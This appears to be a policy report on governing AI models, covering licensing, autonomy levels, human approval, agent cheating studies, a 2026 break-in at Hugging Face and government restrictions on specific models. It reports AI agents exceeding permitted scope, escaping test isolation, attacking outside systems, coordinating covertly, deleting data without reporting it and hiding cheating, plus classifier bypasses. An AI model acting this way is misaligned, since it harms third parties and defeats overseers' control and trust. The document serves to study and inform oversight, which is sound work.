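The argument about cost weakens the case for permanent licensing more than the case for licensing the newest models. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a $100 million training run costs about $1.2 million after four years. A regulator can watch the handful of companies that can afford the first price, but probably not the thousands that can afford the second. A licence would then mainly delay the spread of that ability, as staged release does. Howard's argument about concentration is harder to answer, because an effective licence does leave fewer people with the most capable models.

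Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure over licensing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe, though it did not require a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A later California law requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The EU can order a dangerous model off the market, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

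China's rules come closer to a licence. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But the assessment concentrates on political and other forbidden content, so it provides little evidence of how well a regulator could judge a model's ability to write exploits or help make a weapon.

### Capture and small firms

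Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees instead of the public. Critics of Altman's proposal suspected that OpenAI wanted a licence its future competitors couldn't get. A regulator of the most capable models would be unusually vulnerable to capture, because most people who understand those models work for a few companies, and the regulator would depend on those companies for staff, evidence and tests.

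Utah shows that regulators can face pressure both to approve AI and to restrict it. The state's AI office has a legal mandate to protect the public and to foster innovation, so it has some reason to want the pilots to succeed. The medical board consists largely of doctors, who understand the dangers but whose profession would also lose work to a cheap AI prescriber. The state publishes its contracts with the companies and requires monthly reports, including how often doctors disagree with the AI. These give outsiders better evidence for judging the dispute than either side's motives.

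A licence also costs small firms more per customer, because much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of customers. California charges only $3,275 to process a deployment application, but the testing and the safety case cost far more. If they cost $5 million, spread over a year's rides, they would add about 19 cents per ride for a company the size of Waymo and $50 per ride for a start-up that gave 100,000 rides.

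Regulators can reduce this burden by requiring less evidence where less can go wrong. California requires 10,000 test miles for slow vehicles, 50,000 for ordinary cars and a million for heavy trucks. Utah lets a start-up begin with 100 patients and a few creams. Small firms gain less from this when the danger comes from a model's capabilities, because a ten-person company's model could help someone make a weapon as well as a large company's could.

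## Can permission depend on how independently an AI acts?

Nolla's acne AI in Utah works from the same short drug list at every stage of its trial, and only the physicians' supervision changes. People can also vary how closely they supervise an AI agent (an AI system that can take actions as well as write text) in almost any job. For example, the same model can suggest a payment, make it once a person agrees, or make it without asking.

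Restrictions on subjects and users don't limit how independently an AI acts. An accountant can pass every identity check and never mention a restricted subject, and their AI agent can still pay the wrong supplier.

### The six levels for cars

The usual model for autonomy levels comes from vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its scale in 2014:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
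|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

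The levels describe how the car and the person divide the work, not how well the car drives, so a level 4 system can be worse than a level 2 system. The biggest change comes at level 3, where the person may stop watching the road. This is awkward because someone who has been reading email for half an hour may suddenly have to drive. Waymo's cars are at level 4, and California's driverless permits specify the conditions in which they can operate.

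Cars are an easier case than office software. Driving is a single task, and a passenger can usually see when it goes wrong. An office agent may move between email, spreadsheets and a bank account, and the company using it may not notice a misdirected payment until the supplier complains.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define an agent's level by the role it leaves to its user. These are the five roles, applied to an agent that handles a company's invoices:

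| User's role | What the agent does | What the accountant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Reads an invoice or fills in a form when asked | Plans the work and makes the payments |
| 2. Collaborator | Matches invoices to orders while the accountant handles disputes | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and processes the whole batch, asking for advice along the way | Answers questions and requests changes |
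| 4. Approver | Does everything except the actions that need approval | Approves or rejects those actions |
| 5. Observer | Pays every invoice and resolves any problems alone | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off |

The same model could fit any of the five rows. In Feng and colleagues' view, the developer chooses the level of autonomy, which does not rise automatically as models improve. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only add up totals but runs all night unsupervised has high autonomy and little power to do harm. One that can use the company's bank account but asks before every transfer has low autonomy and much more power to do harm.

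A company can allow an AI agent different levels of independence for different tasks within the same job. It could let the agent enter invoice data without approval, require approval for payments, and let only a person change a supplier's bank details, because one fraudulent change could divert every later payment to that supplier.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence of how it involves its users. The body would then run private tests and issue a certificate that other companies and their agents could read.

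Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. If the company let its invoice agent edit the supplier database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change could get a faster review.

To find an agent's level, a tester would leave it alone with a set of tasks. If it reached the required score, it would be at level 5. If not, the tester would add approvals, then advice, and then closer collaboration until the agent reached the score. This would correctly identify an invoice agent that can't pay without the accountant's approval. But the test measures only how much help an agent needs. The accountant also needs to know whether the agent could bypass the approval step.

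Adjacent levels of autonomy can also be almost equally dangerous. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs one quick approval to do something risky may be no safer than one that needs none.

### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%.

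Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

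Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 1 in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that its business customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit.

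People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, so people supervised less where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. These figures predate the Fable and Astra models.

### Do people read what they approve?

There is little direct evidence on how often people approve an action without reading it. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That could mean people click without looking, but careful people would also approve most requests from an agent that rarely made mistakes. To tell the difference, a researcher could mix a few obviously bad requests in with the good ones and count how often people approved the bad ones.

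Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at the approver level, and that an agent with the wrong goals could gradually get an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Willison also thinks that "confirmation fatigue is real" and prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software does much of the approving. But he notes that in one set of results, auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

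Approval weakens as volume grows. An accountant who checks 400 invoices in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare an invoice with the order. If the agent makes it possible to process 4,000 invoices a day, the accountant has about seven seconds for each. The accountant still approves every payment but can't be checking much.

Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in less friction, but its argument is sound when there are many actions to approve. Suppose the accountant had to approve only large payments, new suppliers and changed bank details, and these made up 2% of the 4,000 invoices. The accountant would then have six minutes to check each of those 80. But a fraudster who learned the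 payment limit could send invoices just below it.

### Do agents stay within their limits?

An approval rule works only if the agent stops where it should. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked this in cybersecurity tests that did not prompt the models to cheat. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned.

All five models cheated, in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. In one run, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alert. Models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked. The true rates could be higher because the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

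Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. Each model attempts 25 scenarios several times, and Gray Swan measures how often it cheats. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the figures for models that don't appear on the tracker's front page:

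| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences near the top could easily be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret so that they don't end up in training data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly.

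Even the best score is too high for some jobs. If an agent faced 100 situations like Gray Swan's and had a 0.8% chance of cheating in each, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. If its chance in each were 4.1%, the overall chance would be over 98%.

Developers can also test a new model on work that resembles their own. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large and realistic, but the result is relative, so Astra could still misbehave often if Sol's rate was high. A flag is also only a monitor's judgement that something went wrong.

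Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users of agents misbehaving, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. The reports are unverified, and they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out, broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. No person had told them to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models.

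*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave messages for each other. Faisal puts the total at roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages.

The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Much of the effort was pointless. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that the test would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

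One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and paused. When another agent posted a go-ahead, the first treated it as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. In the Knight Institute essay, a user can be another AI, so an agent could in principle give approval. A rule about approval therefore has to specify who can give it.

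OpenAI's safeguards for customers didn't apply to these tests. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it deliberately switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. This is reasonable, because a company can't set the right safeguards for an ability its tests didn't reveal. But it means a model can have the fewest restrictions before release, when the developer knows least about how it behaves. A rule that applied only at release would never have covered the main model, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

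The safeguards would probably have helped. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, models became over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

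OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing. Astra-class models must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, so checks apply before internal use as well as before external release.

The break-in also creates a problem for certificates, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An outside body that tested each agent separately could therefore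 certify all of them and miss most of the cheating, so it would also have to test them together.

### How much independence should agents have?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue for a firm limit. They think the risk to people rises as users hand over more control. They would rule out systems that can write and run their own code beyond the limits people have set, and they prefer agents that leave some control with a person.

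Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of the highest level of autonomy may usually outweigh the benefits, but they see two possible exceptions. A person may make the results worse by interfering in work that is too complicated to follow, and an agent in a sealed environment may be unable to affect the outside world. The first exception is reasonable if the developer can prove it for a particular task. The second looks much weaker after July 2026, because OpenAI had wrongly thought its agents were sealed in.

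The break-in is also a problem for Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to ban the development of fully autonomous agents. OpenAI built capable agents that it meant to keep within limits, but the limits didn't hold. The ban would have prevented the break-in only if it also required developers to prove that their limits worked.

Another position is that an agent should earn autonomy through its record, as Nolla's AI has to do in Utah. This rewards good performance and gives the developer a reason to report results. But a convincing record takes time. To show with 95% confidence that an invoice agent makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 invoices, a company would need about 30,000 invoices without one, which would take 75 working days at 400 a day. The developer might well replace the model before the trial ended, and the old model's record would then be weak evidence about the new one.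 A clean record on routine invoices is also a poor guide to how the agent would respond to an impossible task or a persuasive message from another agent.

Some requirements could apply at every level of autonomy. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and completing the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

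The rule about failing a task addresses the behaviour that caused most of the trouble in July. Shutdown is a useful last resort, but someone has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's security team received its alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its side. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down the most dangerous activity without waiting for a person.

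## What happened when governments restricted particular models in 2026?

Developers set most of the limits described so far, and driving and medical regulators set most of the rest. In June 2026 the US government also began to decide who could use particular AI models. It announced a voluntary review on 2 June. On 12 June it used a compulsory power, and two models went offline for everyone.

### The executive order of 2 June

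President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The test measures only cyber abilities, so a model whose one unusual skill was designing biological viruses would not be covered.

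A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. If a developer planned to give a model to selected security companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September, three months before the public.

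All of this is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. But that limit applies only to the order itself, and the Commerce Department kept its existing power to control exports. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had a 90-day window.

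The order also tries to help defenders. Agencies must make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A shortage of people to check and fix flaws slowed Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and the clearinghouse could ease that shortage if it works.

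### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive cited national security but gave no specific details.

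The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Berlin.

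In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. So for several days the government permitted Mythos 5 while still restricting Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes some sense, because Mythos 5 was going to a short list of US organisations, while Fable 5 would go to the public.

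The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's cooperation on its next model is therefore less voluntary than it appears from the June order.

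Customers abroad had lost the models because of a decision their own governments had no say in. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

### Why a narrow order became a total shutdown

The order barred only foreign nationals from using the two models and allowed Americans to keep using both. Although written as a granular restriction, it was binary in practice because the means of enforcing it could not separate the two groups.

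Suppose a model has 1,000 users. Of the 400 in the United States, 370 are Americans and 30 are foreign nationals. Of the 600 abroad, 590 are foreign nationals and 10 are Americans. The company can see roughly where its users are, so it could block everyone abroad within hours. That would block 590 of the 620 foreign nationals and wrongly cut off 10 of the 380 Americans. But the order also applies to the 30 foreign nationals in the United States, and the company can't tell them apart from the Americans there. The only way to block all 620 at once is to cut off all 380 Americans too.

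An order to block users by country would have looked cruder but left far more people with access. Some people would have evaded it by disguising their location, and the Commerce Department may have thought this would be too easy for a foreign intelligence service. But even a perfect nationality check wouldn't stop such a service from paying an American to type its requests.

With more time, Anthropic could have asked users to prove their nationality, but most US driving licences don't show citizenship and many Americans have no passport. Anthropic would also have had to collect identity documents from a huge number of people who only wanted help with spreadsheets or homework.

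Business customers make the problem harder. A hospital's scheduling software might automatically send requests to Fable 5 using one key for the whole hospital, so Anthropic would see the hospital's key but not which nurse asked for a different shift. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might need to identify which of their staff were foreign nationals and which internal tools and AI agents sent requests to a restricted model. A small business may not know which model its software uses.

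Mythos 5 returned on 26 June under a new rule that Anthropic could apply. The government approved a set of organisations, and Anthropic restored access for them without having to establish the nationality of every potential user.

### The dispute over the grounds

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had reason to take this seriously, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and in April Anthropic had thought an earlier model of this kind too dangerous for general release. If Fable 5's classifiers failed badly, anyone could have used the model's dangerous abilities. On 12 June, officials may not have known how large a gap the researchers had found.

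Anthropic argued that the gap was small because it had found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same results. A foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have done the same thing with a Chinese model, which the Commerce Department had no power to switch off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover, could also do it. Fable 5 added almost no risk for this technique.

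Anthropic also objected to the standard. It expects every model to have some jailbreaks, so it argued that withdrawing a model after any narrow bypass would stop nearly every new release. It does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had an interest in getting the order lifted, but outside experts criticised it too. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw any factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

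The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, later examined the safeguards from before and after the order. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restriction.

A short emergency halt would still have been defensible, because officials can't wait for a complete investigation while a possibly dangerous model is in public use. But when Anthropic announced the suspension on 12 June, it reported that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results. The government could have tested that claim within days, yet it kept Fable 5 restricted for 18 days. Officials may have had other evidence, but Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account, so outsiders had little to check.

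The settlement also changed a granular control, Anthropic's classifier. The stricter version blocks more harmless coding, so programmers who had lost the model for nearly three weeks got back a slightly less useful one.

Anthropic also made broader commitments that may prove more useful. It promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for the government's tests. If officials had tested Fable 5's classifiers thoroughly against other models before 9 June, they would have had a better idea of how much one bypass mattered. But Anthropic had worked with the government to test the safeguards before launch, so early access alone isn't enough. Both sides also need to agree beforehand on which kinds of failure justify withdrawing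 a model.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first be available only to customers approved by the Trump administration. There were roughly 20 of these customers, and OpenAI didn't name them. The administration had asked for the restriction, although the voluntary framework in the June order wasn't ready yet.

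OpenAI judged Sol to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and below OpenAI's threshold for the highest risk. The company accepted that the model might pose unforeseen dangers, especially if people combined it with other tools. It had also planned stronger safeguards and a phased release, so some of the delay might have happened anyway.

This restriction was much easier to apply than the order on Fable 5, because OpenAI only had to check a short list of customers and nobody lost a tool they already relied on. But access was far narrower than under Anthropic's own programme, which had given about 200 organisations access to Mythos models by early June. Defenders outside OpenAI's list had to wait, however trustworthy they were.

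OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that political appointees were choosing, company by company, who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

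Trahan's objection would apply even if all 20 choices were good. The government hadn't said publicly how a company could qualify, so a rejected company couldn't know whether it had failed on security or on politics. Vetting by developers has a similar weakness, but a customer refused by one developer can try another, while a government can block access to every US developer's newest model at once.

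OpenAI could have refused in theory, but that would have been a considerable risk, because the government had forced the newest models from OpenAI's main rival offline two weeks earlier.

### The framework that stayed private

The administration went through the framework with companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it. Axios reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. A month later the definition was still unclear, and one person told Axios that the government was in effect telling the industry that developers know when they are making a new frontier model.

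That may be enough for Anthropic and OpenAI, which talk to officials regularly, but it is less useful to a smaller developer that wasn't invited to the meetings. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It makes sense to keep the cyber test itself secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. That concern doesn't apply to the rules about who must be consulted, how long a review lasts or which companies can take part.

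During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, log everyone who used them and limit employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release, so the results should apply to the version that people will use. But a review that late cannot prevent harm during training or internal testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

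The framework also leaves out open-weight models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that these include the models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek the US government's approval, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

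This limits what the US can do, but it leaves a gap for American open models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and repair its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once they have been downloaded. A review before release would therefore be more useful for open models than for closed ones.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft applies when a company deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology, but not when people abroad use a model through a website, app, software service or programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model.

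A Chinese company could therefore let a French business use its best model over the internet, but might need a licence to install that model on a server in France. This is nearly the reverse of the US order in June, which barred foreigners from using a model that never left Anthropic's control.

| Measure | What it restricts | What the company must know |
|---|---|---|
| US order, 12 June | Use by any foreign national | The nationality of every user |
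| Mythos 5's return, 26 June | Use by organisations without approval | Which organisation has the account |
| GPT-5.6's first release | Use by customers without approval | Which customer has the account |
| China's draft, October | Moving restricted technology abroad | Where it sends its own technology |

The Chinese rule is easier to follow because a company knows where it sends its own models. It should also be less disruptive, since foreign customers can keep using the services and Chinese companies can keep selling them.

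The draft mainly protects technology from being copied and is less suited to preventing misuse. China's commerce ministry said it was partly concerned about AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. A criminal abroad could still ask for such software through a website, unless the developer blocked the request. The draft does keep models on servers where their developers can screen requests and close accounts.

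Some of the draft rules ban exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones across AI, biomedicine and solar power. Companies would be barred from exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, or of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. These bans would do the public little harm, because few foreign customers have a legitimate need for an agent designed to run a Chinese ministry.

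The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Controlling it would achieve little, since anyone can already get a copy. New open releases would need a licence, though the ministry promised a simpler process for them. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, while the government prepares the final rules. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Unlike the US framework, China's would thus include a check just before the weights become public, which is the last point at which a government can stop them from spreading.

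The draft could still change, because the public consultation closed only on 15 November. In July, Chinese officials had also discussed stricter measures, including limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

### The White House accord

The US government's next step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not restrict any particular model. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and the government refers to xAI as SpaceX in later statements.

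The accord calls for four layers of checks on the most advanced models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
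- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These duties apply during training as well as after release, so they cover a period that the June order's review would mostly miss. Companies must also make sure their models don't break into other systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

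The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text does not rule out future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord may have some indirect legal force in California, where a large developer that wrote the accord's controls into its published safety framework could face a penalty for ignoring them.

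The September text had no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
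| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic standards that its controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The board meeting is only an aim, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor hasn't tested anything yet. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so one company could pass its audit with controls that would fail another's.

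## How much risk does granular control remove for the benefit it costs?

The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire by the end of December can check whether a control works as designed. A control can pass that check and still block too much useful work for the harm it prevents. To judge that, a researcher would need to know how much harm happens with the control in place, how much would happen without it, and how much useful work it prevents. All three depend on what people do when the control stops them. An attacker may switch to another model, and so may a programmer fixing a bug.

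### What people can do without the model

Suppose criminals would break into 20 hospitals a year with no AI, 50 with the best open-weight model, and 80 with an unrestricted version of the newest hosted model. The marginal risk of the newest model is the 30 break-ins a year it adds beyond the open-weight model, so a gate on the newest model can't prevent more than 30. If the open-weight model were as useful to criminals as the newest one, even a perfect gate would prevent none.

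The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured something close to marginal risk in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. But a person who loses access to one model is rarely left with only the internet. A study of what restricting access to that model achieves should therefore give the comparison group the best model that nobody controls.

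*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in August. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before users receive the updated browser. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from that code and wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A classifier that blocks the same task on a hosted model therefore prevents little harm, because an attacker can download GLM-5.3.

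Marginal risk can mislead when each developer considers only its own model. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and neither has a gate. Each can truthfully claim that adding one would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other company's model. If both add gates, attackers lose the ability. Rivals often do reach an ability at about the same time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's long attack simulations. Claude Mythos Preview had completed it shortly before. Once an equally capable model has open weights, though, gates on the hosted models can't keep the ability from attackers.

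### What the cybersecurity gates hold back

On 1 December 2026 AISI published tests of three OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which gives an idea of the abilities those safeguards restrict. The models had to break into Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to build it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, and that the models had no human help.

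| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
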